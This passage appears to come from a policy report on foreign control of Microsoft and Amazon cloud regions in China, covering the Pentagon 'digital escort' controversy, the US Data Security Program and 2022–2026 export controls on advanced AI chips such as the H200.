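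### What full ownership would change

If Microsoft or Amazon obtained an approval and ran a region through a wholly owned China subsidiary, some of the answers to the seven questions about control would change more than others.

| Question | With a licensed operator | With a wholly owned subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the buildings and machines? | Varies, and is often unclear | The subsidiary could own or rent both |
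| Who owns the software? | The Western company | No change |
| Who has administrative access? | The operator, with some Western support | The subsidiary's staff |
| Who contracts with customers? | The operator | The subsidiary |
| Who holds the keys? | The operator or the customer | The subsidiary or the customer |
| Whose authorities can give orders? | China's to the operator; American orders may not reach the data | China's to the subsidiary; American orders to the parent are stronger |
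| Who must approve the chips? | The United States, for chips that its export rules control | No change |

Administrative access would be the largest gain. The Western company could repair and update its own systems without asking a partner, and would no longer be training a possible competitor. It still could not run the region from Seattle, because the Level 3 security standard would require the maintenance site to be in China, which would leave many of the people with access within reach of the Chinese police.

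Ownership would also strengthen American claims on the data. A parent company usually has a legal right to the records of a wholly owned subsidiary, so it would struggle to deny "control" under the CLOUD Act. China's Data Security Law would still apply to the subsidiary, so the company would face the two governments' conflicting demands more directly than it does now. Google had designed Isolated Region partly to avoid that position. The company might also lose the kind of protection from American privacy law that Apple reportedly saw in GCBD.

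Most duties under Chinese law would stay the same, but they would fall on the Western company's subsidiary instead of its partner. The subsidiary would have to check customers' identities, act on unlawful content, submit to security grading and help the police. The ministry's notice adds regular reporting and random inspections for companies in the pilot. The rule on reporting software flaws would also become clearer, because if Microsoft both made and provided Azure in China, there would be little doubt that it was the supplier.

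Chinese regulators already enforce data rules directly against foreign-owned companies. In September 2025 they penalised the fashion company Dior for sending personal information to its French parent without approval, according to Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. He argues that China's laws place many obligations on companies but few limits on the state's demands for data, which no independent court reviews and which need not be disclosed. Cory advocates for American digital trade, and his claim that this imbalance is deliberate is harder to prove than the imbalance itself. Whether or not it is deliberate, a wholly owned subsidiary would have no more legal protection against a Chinese police order than 21Vianet or Sinnet has. Its parent would be more likely to learn of the order, though, unless Chinese law required the staff who received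 it to keep it secret.

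## Microsoft engineers in China and the US government cloud

For nearly a decade, Microsoft engineers in China helped maintain cloud systems in the United States for the Defense Department. An American company ran these systems, but some of the people who knew how to repair them lived under the authority of the Chinese police. A machine's location, its owner's nationality and its administrators' location are separate facts, so a rule about one may not affect the others.

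ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, revealed the arrangement in July 2025. Microsoft relied on "digital escorts", workers in the United States with security clearances, to enter commands for engineers abroad.

### How an escort worked

Since 2011 the US government has reviewed cloud services through a programme called FedRAMP before federal agencies use them for sensitive data. The Defense Department also had a stricter rule that anyone handling such data must be a US citizen, a US national or a permanent resident. Many of the engineers who understood Microsoft's cloud could not meet that rule because the company had large operations in China, India and the European Union.

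Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with the officials, told ProPublica that they raised the idea of hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. He thought the labour costs would make moving to the cloud too expensive for the government, and escorts became "the path of least resistance". Microsoft began using escorts around 2016.

If a firewall in the Pentagon's cloud needed an update, for example, an engineer in China would file a request to take on the job, and an escort in the United States would pick it up. On an online call, the engineer would briefly describe the work and send the commands, and the escort would paste them into the government's system.

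This arrangement split administrative access between two people. The engineer knew what a command would do but needed the escort to run it, and the escort often could not tell what it would do. On paper the escort was the administrator, but in practice the engineer made most of the technical decisions.

Insight Global, a Microsoft contractor, had a team of about 50 escorts. One escort told ProPublica that the team handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft staff in China. The systems held material that directly supported military operations, but no classified information.

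### Why critics thought the supervision was weak

In January 2025, Insight Global advertised for an escort at a starting wage of $18 an hour. The main requirement was a "secret" clearance, and the advertisement described some technical skills as "nice to have". Years earlier, the US standards agency had recommended escorts for repair work inside government offices, but it said they should be "technically qualified" as well as cleared.

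Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the escort system, said that if an engineer sent a script called "fix_servers.sh" that actually did something harmful, the escort would have no idea. But he thought such a script could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and he saw no extra threat from Microsoft employees in other countries.

A more skilled escort would have reduced that danger. But people involved in the work told ProPublica that the foreign engineers also learned details of how the federal cloud worked, which hackers could exploit. Even an expert escort could not have withheld all of this information, because an engineer needs some of it to make a repair.

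Critics were concerned about China in particular because of its laws. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, said that Chinese citizens and companies would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security forces. He thought Chinese intelligence could place an officer in one of these jobs or question the engineers who already had them.

Several people had warned about the arrangement before ProPublica reported on it. A former Microsoft employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy said they had opposed the idea as too risky before the company adopted it. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline. The inspector general of the department's IT agency interviewed him, then closed the case that August and referred the matter to the agency's managers.

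### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft told ProPublica that its workers abroad "have no direct access to customer data or customer systems". It said it trained escorts to protect data and prevent harm, had an employee in the United States review requests through a process called Lockbox, and checked code for flaws automatically. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the system, said audit logs could also alert Microsoft or the government to problems.

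The statement about direct access is probably accurate, but it does not address the main criticism that engineers could act through someone who did not understand their commands. Logs address it better because they let an expert check the work later, but they are less useful against a command that does immediate damage. The Insight Global escort expected a malicious update to be caught eventually, but did not know whether it would be caught in time.

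Crowley asked a FedRAMP official whether only US citizens had written the code in products that the government bought from other suppliers, such as IBM, and the official could not be sure. His point is fair, because a government that buys commercial software already depends on programmers in many countries. But a company can test a product for weeks before releasing it, whereas an escort might run an engineer's command on a live system during a single call.

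Microsoft's claim that it told the government about the escorts is harder to accept. The company said it had described them in its authorisation documents, but would not show ProPublica the wording. A security plan that Microsoft had given the Defense Department, which ProPublica later obtained, did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers. Microsoft may have mentioned escorts in general terms, but an official who read only that plan would not have learned whom they were escorting.

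### Known harm and possible harm

ProPublica's evidence shows that engineers in China directed work on sensitive systems, that some escorts could not judge that work, and that Microsoft left important facts out of a security plan. ProPublica did not find that any engineer in China had used the escort system to steal data or damage a government network. Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the National Security Agency, speculated that the system might help explain some past attacks.

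Two known attacks on Microsoft products do not show whether the escort system has been exploited. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into the email accounts of senior US officials and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. A federal review board blamed security lapses at Microsoft, and its report did not mention escorts. That omission does not rule out a problem with the escort system, because Coker and another board member, John Sherman, could not recall the board discussing it.

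The other attack was on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, in the summer of 2025. ProPublica reported that Microsoft also used engineers in China to support SharePoint, but did not establish that they had any part in the attack.

The lack of a known attack is only modestly reassuring, because a spy's commands might have looked like ordinary maintenance, and an engineer who passed on details of the system's design might have left no trace in its logs.

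### The Pentagon's response

Within days of the first story, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in response that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain or access the department's systems, ProPublica reported. Microsoft said the same month that it had stopped using engineers in China to support the department's cloud.

In August 2025 Hegseth announced that the Department of Defense had sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" about a "breach of trust". According to ProPublica, this was milder than a "cure notice", which can lead to the end of a contract. Hegseth also required an outside audit of the escort programme, which the department said would cost taxpayers nothing and would examine the code that Chinese nationals had submitted. The department's own experts would separately investigate whether those workers had harmed its cloud systems. The department did not respond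 when ProPublica asked in late December about the progress of the two inquiries.

New Pentagon rules in September 2025 banned IT suppliers from using staff in China on the department's systems. They also required companies to keep a digital record of maintenance by their foreign engineers, ProPublica reported. This requirement implies that the department still allowed some foreign engineers, although Hegseth's first statement suggested it would exclude them all. In August, the department had said that escorted foreign staff might be an acceptable risk, depending partly on their country of origin.

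Congress put the ban into law in the annual defence policy act, which President Trump signed in December 2025. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a summary for government contractors, says the ban covers maintenance, administration and any direct or indirect access, even under the supervision of a US citizen, so an escort no longer makes the access lawful. The ban also covers receiving information from the system, which addresses the danger that an engineer will learn how the system works.

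Accounts differ on whom the law excludes. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) describes a ban on anyone "based in" China and other adversarial countries, while GovWin describes a ban on those countries' citizens. The title of an earlier House proposal also referred to citizenship (Stefanik, 2025, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8*), which gives GovWin's reading some support. On that reading, a Chinese citizen working in Ireland could not maintain the Pentagon's cloud, but an Irish citizen working in Beijing might be able to, unless the Pentagon's own rules prevented it.

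The law also required Hegseth to brief the defence committees of Congress by 1 June 2026 and then once a year for three years, according to ProPublica's story as republished by Asia Times. The briefings must cover security incidents and how well the controls work.

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division and parts of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Education used a Microsoft cloud for less sensitive government data, where escorts also supervised foreign engineers, ProPublica reported. Microsoft suggested that it would stop using engineers in China for this work as well, but the defence act's ban applies only to the Pentagon's cloud.

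FedRAMP may not be a strong safeguard for those departments. In 2024, its reviewers complained that one of Microsoft's largest cloud products lacked proper security documents, but the programme approved it anyway (Dudley and Burke, 2026, *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*). For years, Microsoft had not fully explained how it protected sensitive information moving between servers.

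### The Data Security Program

A broader rule, the Justice Department's Data Security Program, protects Americans' personal data, whether a hospital, a bank or a cloud company holds it. It restricts deals that would give "covered persons" access to such data. These are people and companies with specified ties to six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The program took effect on 8 April 2025, and companies had until 6 October to meet its auditing and reporting duties.

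A Chinese company can fall into that category even if it is American-owned. Suppose Microsoft sets up a wholly owned company in Beijing under Chinese law. The definitions in the Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025) apply as follows.

1. The subsidiary is a foreign person. A company counts as American only if it is organised solely under US law, and the rule gives this very case as an example. A Chinese subsidiary of an American parent is foreign "regardless of the degree of ownership by the parent company".
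2. The subsidiary is also a covered person. A foreign company qualifies if it is organised under Chinese law or has its main place of business in China, whoever owns it. (A foreign company elsewhere also qualifies if covered persons own at least half of it.)
3. Most of its staff are covered persons too. A foreign employee of a covered company qualifies through the job, and a foreigner who lives mainly in China qualifies through residence.

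US citizens and permanent residents are exceptions because they count as American wherever they live. Anyone in the United States, including a Chinese citizen, also counts as American. The Justice Department can still designate any of these people individually.

Microsoft's wholly owned subsidiary is therefore in the same legal category as 21Vianet. If Microsoft instead used a branch, an office that is legally part of the American company, the branch would count as American, but its Chinese employees in Beijing would still be covered persons.

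### Which data and deals the rule restricts

For most types of data, the rule applies only to "bulk" collections, meaning those that reached a set size at some point in the previous 12 months.

| Type of data | Smallest bulk collection |
|---|---:|
| Human genomes | 100 Americans |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as data on proteins | 1,000 Americans |
| Fingerprints, face scans and similar identifiers | 1,000 Americans |
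| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 Americans |
| Finances | 10,000 Americans |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 Americans |

The programme covers any amount of precise location data from listed sensitive government sites, or of personal data that someone markets as being about government staff. It does not protect military plans or computer network designs, since neither is personal data.

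Americans may not knowingly sell covered data to a covered person or license access to it. They also may not give a covered person access to bulk genomic or similar biological data in any type of deal. For other data, the rule permits agreements with suppliers, employees and investors if the American company follows the government's security requirements. These allow measures such as masking or encrypting the data, according to the Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025), a set of questions and answers.

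If Microsoft paid its Beijing subsidiary to maintain a database with the health records of 10,000 Americans, the agreement would therefore be lawful only with those protections. If the database held the genomes of 100 Americans, Microsoft could not lawfully give the subsidiary any access to it, even if the genomes were encrypted, because the rule treats encrypted genomes the same as unencrypted ones.

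A cloud provider breaks these rules only if it knew, or should have known, what it was doing. An infrastructure-as-a-service provider may not know what its customers store, but one that specialises in healthcare would find it harder to claim ignorance. In one of the Justice Department's examples, such a company hires IT staff in a country of concern who can access a clinic's encrypted genomic data, and the department concludes that the company should have known.

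The rule also leaves a gap for foreign cloud providers. An American company may store genomic data with one that is not a covered person, even if the provider's database managers live in China, as long as nobody set up the arrangement to evade the rule. An American provider could not give staff in China the same access.

### What the exemptions allow

The exemption for corporate groups lets an American company share data with its own subsidiary in China for routine administration, such as payroll, business travel and taxes. Microsoft can therefore send its Beijing subsidiary the records it needs to pay American employees' expenses. The exemption does not cover research, such as sending a Chinese subsidiary bulk financial data to develop a software tool.

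Cloud maintenance is a harder case because the exemption also covers customer support. An engineer who uses a customer's record to answer a question has a good claim to the exemption, but an engineer with standing access to a live database has a much weaker one.

Another exemption covers the US government's official business, including work under a federal contract. Microsoft did the escorted maintenance of the Pentagon's cloud under such contracts, so the Data Security Program probably did not restrict it, even though the program was already in force when ProPublica's story appeared. The Pentagon's rules and the defence act ended the practice.

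### Moving the engineers

These laws use different tests, so moving an engineer out of China may satisfy one of them and not another.

| Microsoft engineer | Covered person under the Data Security Program? | Barred from the Pentagon's cloud if the defence act depends on citizenship? | Barred if it depends on location? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in Beijing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese citizen in Dublin, still employed by the China subsidiary | Yes | Yes | No |
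| Chinese citizen in Dublin, employed by an Irish subsidiary | No | Yes | No |
| Chinese citizen in Seattle | No | Yes | No |
| US citizen in Beijing | No | No | Yes |

Microsoft had begun offering such moves before either law took effect. In May 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft had asked roughly 700 to 800 people in its cloud and AI operations in China to consider transferring to countries including the United States, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. Microsoft described the transfers as optional, so the figure doesn't show how many people left.

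In July 2025, Amazon closed the AI research laboratory it had opened in Shanghai in 2018, according to the *Financial Times*. One of the laboratory's scientists attributed the closure to strategic adjustments amid tension between the United States and China. Amazon confirmed that it was cutting jobs in some AWS teams but did not say how many were at the laboratory. The closure did not change who ran Amazon's cloud regions in China.

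## Which advanced chips a China region may install

American chip controls depend on the hardware and its destination, so they apply to a server in Beijing whether Amazon or Sinnet owns it. China now also decides which American chips may enter the mainland, so installing processors such as Nvidia's H200 in a China region requires permission from both governments.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

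In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added two entries to the list of goods controlled under the Export Administration Regulations: 3A090 for powerful AI processors and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Exporting either to China now required a licence. BIS (2023) said that China wanted such chips to develop AI that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

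Under the first version of 3A090, a chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, met both conditions. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same TPP but links of 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence.

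BIS closed that gap with a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023. It dropped the condition on link speed, so any data centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. To catch smaller chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers, it also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls into the strictest category, 3A090.a, if its performance density is at least 5.92. Somewhat weaker chips fall into 3A090.b.

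The 2023 rule kept the licensing requirements for all of China and extended controls to more countries, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023). BIS would review applications for China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it expects to refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve.

Neither rule required a data centre to remove chips it had obtained lawfully. An operator that had installed A100s in Beijing in 2021 could keep running them but would need a licence to import more. The controls therefore affect a China region gradually, as its equipment ages and its customers want faster machines.

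### The headquarters test and the AI Diffusion Rule

Since 17 November 2023 BIS has also applied a headquarters test to advanced chips. Exporters need a licence to supply them to a company based in a Country Group D:5 country or Macau, or to one whose ultimate parent is based there, even if the chips are going elsewhere. Without this test, a Chinese company could buy chips through a subsidiary in a country with looser controls.

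The headquarters test makes no difference for a server going to Beijing, because the destination already triggers the licence requirement. It matters if an operator wants to expand abroad. VNET's subsidiaries, for example, would be subject to the test anywhere in the world because the group has its headquarters in Beijing.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made the status of this test unclear. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the rule as requiring licenses worldwide for the most powerful chips and controlling the weights of closed AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). The rule moved the headquarters requirement for 3A090.a chips to a different part of the EAR and made it part of the new worldwide licensing requirement.

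Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would formally rescind it later. This left exporters unsure whether BIS was still enforcing the headquarters test inside the worldwide requirement. The law firm Pillsbury reports that in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, to examine the announcement's legal status.

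On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters test was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and had remained in force. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) likewise interprets the guidance to mean that BIS had suspended only requirements based on destination, and only for deals with no company caught by the headquarters test. The guidance allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice.

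The confusion concerned Chinese companies' purchases in countries where the chips had needed no licence before the AI Diffusion Rule, and did not affect shipments to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security finally removed the rule from the Export Administration Regulations in November 2026, through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mainly concerns renting chips.

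When BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Huawei Ascend processors, risked violating American export controls, with penalties up to imprisonment (*BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*). This makes it harder for a China region to use Chinese chips in place of American ones. Sinnet could buy Ascend processors under Chinese law, but Amazon would take a legal risk if its engineers adapted AWS to run on them.

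### Which chips became eligible in January 2026

The United States relaxed its policy after trade negotiations with China. President Trump said in 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two performance limits. Exporters still need a licence, which officials can refuse.

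The chip's TPP must be less than 21,000, and its total memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can move data to and from its memory chips, must be less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The manufacturers' published specifications give these results:

| Chip | TPP, approximate | Memory bandwidth, GB per second | Within both limits? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
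| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The TPP limit is just above the MI325X's TPP, which suggests that BIS chose it to include that chip. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, far exceeds the limit. BIS also restricts the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so a new chip designed for China to fall just below the limits would not qualify.

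The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States. Shipments are counted from the product's American launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 500,000. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.

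The policy covers only exports from the United States, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports a 25 percent tariff on bringing them into the United States. An independent laboratory based there must test samples from every shipment before it leaves, and the laboratory may not have a financial stake in any company involved in the sale.

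Re-exports and in-country transfers remain under the presumption of denial. If Amazon had spare H200 servers in Singapore, it could not use the new policy to send them to Beijing.

### Screening the customers

Several of the conditions concern cloud services directly. An exporter must describe how the "ultimate consignee", the company in China that receives the chips, will check its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. The consignee must describe its physical security and keep out military and military-intelligence users, as well as companies on the Entity List, a US export blacklist.

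The exporter must then give BIS a list of the intended infrastructure-as-a-service customers that are located in China or seven other places, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there. Such customers might be a small share of the total in an ordinary American region, but Azure's China region accepts only legal entities in mainland China, so the list would have to include every customer intended to use the chips.

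That is hard to combine with a public cloud, where a new customer can open an account and start a machine the same week. 21Vianet could reserve its H200s for a few named companies, but it could not easily offer them to every customer. BIS allows for some limits of this kind, since it expects the receiving facility to "manage and limit" the computing it rents out.

Another condition covers models trained on the chips. The exporter must verify that neither the consignee nor its cloud customers will transfer such a model's weights to an end user not disclosed on the licence, unless BIS agrees. The consignee and its customers also may not give a banned party remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. An operator can put these terms in its contracts but would struggle to enforce them, because it does not normally look at what a customer does inside a virtual machine.

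These duties look heavier than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suggested in its estimate of the paperwork. It expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work in total, or 17 minutes per application. That may be enough time to fill in the form, but hardly enough to collect a list of customers and an account of how the consignee screens them.

The American technology provider would also depend for much of this information on its Chinese partner, which signs the customers. Sinnet might hesitate to provide a customer list for a US agency that also investigates export violations. China's Data Security Law restricts what companies may give to foreign law enforcement agencies, although it is unclear whether this covers a licence application. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but its officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect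 a data centre in China.

### One server, two possible owners

Suppose Amazon wants to add a server with eight H200s to its Beijing region. The server's total TPP is about 127,000, but the limit of 21,000 appears to apply to each chip separately, since BIS defines memory bandwidth for a single chip. The server would therefore be eligible for case-by-case review.

In the first version, Amazon's subsidiary in Beijing buys the server and keeps it in Sinnet's data centre. This resembles the arrangement before the 2017 sale, though by Amazon's account of Chinese law, it may no longer be possible. In the second version, Sinnet buys the server.

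| | Amazon's subsidiary owns it | Sinnet owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter | The American company that ships it, such as Amazon or a server maker | The same |
| Ultimate consignee | Probably Amazon's subsidiary | Sinnet |
| Operator | Sinnet | Sinnet |
| End user | Sinnet, and perhaps Amazon's subsidiary | Sinnet |
| Remote end users | Customers who rent the server | The same |
| American licence needed? | Yes | Yes |
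| Review policy | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions | The same |

The exporter needs a licence in either version because the server is going to China. Sinnet would also meet the headquarters test.

The January 2026 review policy applies to "end-users located in either China or Macau", whatever their nationality, so American ownership does not bring more favourable treatment. If an application also meets the criteria of another review policy, the January one prevails. BIS did distinguish by ownership for chip factories in October 2022, when it presumed denial for factories in China owned by Chinese companies and promised case-by-case review for those owned by multinationals.

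US chip export rules favour American companies in some other countries. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Amazon could use that exemption for a server in Singapore, but not for one in China.

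Ownership changes who must supply the evidence. If Sinnet owns the server, Sinnet is the consignee that must describe its screening, and it also signs the customers. If Amazon's subsidiary owns the server, the subsidiary is the consignee, but it would have to rely on Sinnet's procedures because Sinnet chooses who may rent the machine. An application that named only the subsidiary would mislead BIS about who could use the chips. American officials might still use their discretion to trust an application from Amazon's subsidiary more, since they have power over its parent.

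The difference would matter more if Amazon's subsidiary later sold the server to Sinnet, as it sold equipment in 2017. The sale could count as an in-country transfer to a new end user, and BIS would presume denial even though it had licensed the original export. Amazon could argue that Sinnet had been an end user from the start, so the sale changed only the owner. That argument would be much stronger if the original licence had named Sinnet as an end user, so the companies would need to settle their roles before the server left the United States.

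### What has been licensed and shipped

Reuters reported that by May 2026 the United States had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that in July the United States was licensing a wider group of buyers, but deliveries were still negligible. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August.

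American reluctance does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) noted that Nvidia also left Chinese data centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter.

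AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 H200s were by then waiting in Hong Kong, citing two people familiar with the matter. Nvidia cannot have booked all of these as sales in that quarter, because $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 is $4,000 a chip, far below the market price. Nvidia or its distributors may still have owned many of them, or the estimate may be too high.

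Hong Kong counts as part of China under the EAR, so a chip stored there has already been exported to China, which requires an American licence. Moving it to the licensed buyer's data centre in Beijing would complete the same delivery. Selling it to a different company would be an in-country transfer, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial to any licence application.

### China's own limits

Beijing has kept most of these chips out because it does not want Chinese companies to depend more on American technology. It considers imports case by case. Several large internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s in the months before November 2026, but the government had not approved large-scale imports. The United States was understood to have licensed each buyer for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally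 reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

Chinese officials have also tried to influence how companies use the chips. In July they told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that the companies could get permission to buy limited numbers for training models, according to a report in The Information cited by AsiaOne. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference (running a finished model).

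This policy suits a company that trains its own models better than it suits a China region. A cloud operator rents machines to many customers, some of whom will use them for inference, and it cannot promise in advance what each will do. An application from Sinnet could therefore be awkward for both US officials, who want to know who the customers are, and Chinese officials, who want to know what the customers will use the chips for.

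Data centres with state funding can face a stricter limit. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had told new data centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and had ordered those less than 30 percent complete to remove foreign ones. AWS had a hardware venture with the provincial government in Ningxia, so the rule could matter there if the venture or its successor still pays for equipment.

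Beijing has been more tolerant of weaker American processors, or at least Chinese companies expected it to be. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Chinese officials could limit these imports too, so the cards may not all be delivered.

The shortage has raised prices on the unofficial market. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. A licensed operator could hardly buy servers for a China region on this market, because it would risk breaking the export rules and losing American technical support.

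### What customers can rent

The Nvidia processors that both Azure and AWS have offered in mainland China are the V100, introduced in 2017, and the T4, introduced in 2018. Both fall below the thresholds at which the United States requires an export licence.

| Nvidia processor | TPP, approximate | Azure and AWS in China | Azure and AWS abroad |
|---|---:|---|---|
| T4 | 1,040 | Both have offered it | Both have offered it |
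| V100 | 2,000 | Both have offered it | Both have offered it |
| H200 | 15,800 | No known offer | Both offer it |
| Blackwell generation, such as the B200 | 36,000 | No known offer; too powerful for the January 2026 policy | Both offer it |

The table lists types that customers have been able to rent over the years, not the current catalogue. Providers withdraw old machines, and the V100 is near the end of its life. Operators may also have added newer processors that stay below the thresholds.

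An H200 has roughly eight times the V100's TPP, and the difference in memory can matter even more. A language model with 70 billion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number, takes up 140 gigabytes. A server with eight 16-gigabyte V100s has only 128 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the model would not fit. Eight H200s have more than 1,100 gigabytes. The older chips still work well enough for smaller models, image recognition and much ordinary business software.

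Amazon also designs its own AI chips, called Trainium. The second generation has a TPP of about 10,700, so it needs a licence for China but falls within the January 2026 limits. The volume cap could still exclude it, because it limits exports to half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States. Amazon has mostly kept its Trainium chips in its own data centres and rented out access to them. If BIS counted only chips shipped to other companies, Amazon's cap could be close to zero.

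Reuters has named Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among the approved H200 buyers, but not 21Vianet, Sinnet or NWCD. Alibaba and Tencent run large public clouds. If they are allowed to rent out their H200s, a customer in Beijing may find better American chips on those clouds than in the regions that run Microsoft's and Amazon's software.

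## The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

A Chinese company can use an H200 chip without bringing it into China. It can rent one in Singapore or Malaysia, send its data there over the internet and download the results. American export rules generally allowed this until November 2026, even for companies that could not legally buy the chip.

### Renting before the rule

BIS advised in January 2009 that its rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity over a network, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Exporting means sending someone a machine, a program or technical information, and a customer who rents a machine over a network receives none of these. BIS similarly held that foreigners could use a program on an American server if they could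 not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

Nvidia introduced the A100 eleven years after the first opinion. After the United States restricted such chips in October 2022, Amazon needed a licence to ship an A100 to a university in Shenzhen, but under the opinions it did not need one to let the university use an A100 located in another country.

In August 2024 Reuters examined more than 50 tender documents in public Chinese databases. It found at least 11 Chinese institutions that had sought restricted American chips or AI services through the cloud, four of which named Amazon as the provider. Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, through a Chinese intermediary on an AWS account with access to A100 and H100 chips. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, planned to spend 184,000 yuan on AWS because Alibaba could not supply enough computing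 power for the lab's language model, but it told Reuters that it had not gone ahead. Sichuan University bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure.

Amazon replied that it complied with American trade law, which was very probably true under BIS's opinions. Most of these purchases were small. At Amazon's list price at the time, the amount Shenzhen University spent would have rented one server with eight H100s for about 12 days. But an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China sought 500 servers with eight A100s each. Reuters could not identify the cloud provider behind that contract, so those chips may have been in China.

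Renting chips abroad has since become more important to China's AI companies. In October 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027 (Chan 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, Associated Press). The forecast assumed that the renting could continue.

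In May 2025, BIS had already warned chip suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew that a cloud provider would train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

### Who wrote the new rule

BIS released an "interim final rule" on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote it and directed BIS to issue it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI, under an executive order.)

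Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their rules. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had never seen BIS do so, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS gave no reason for the announcement, which may reflect a disagreement within the government.

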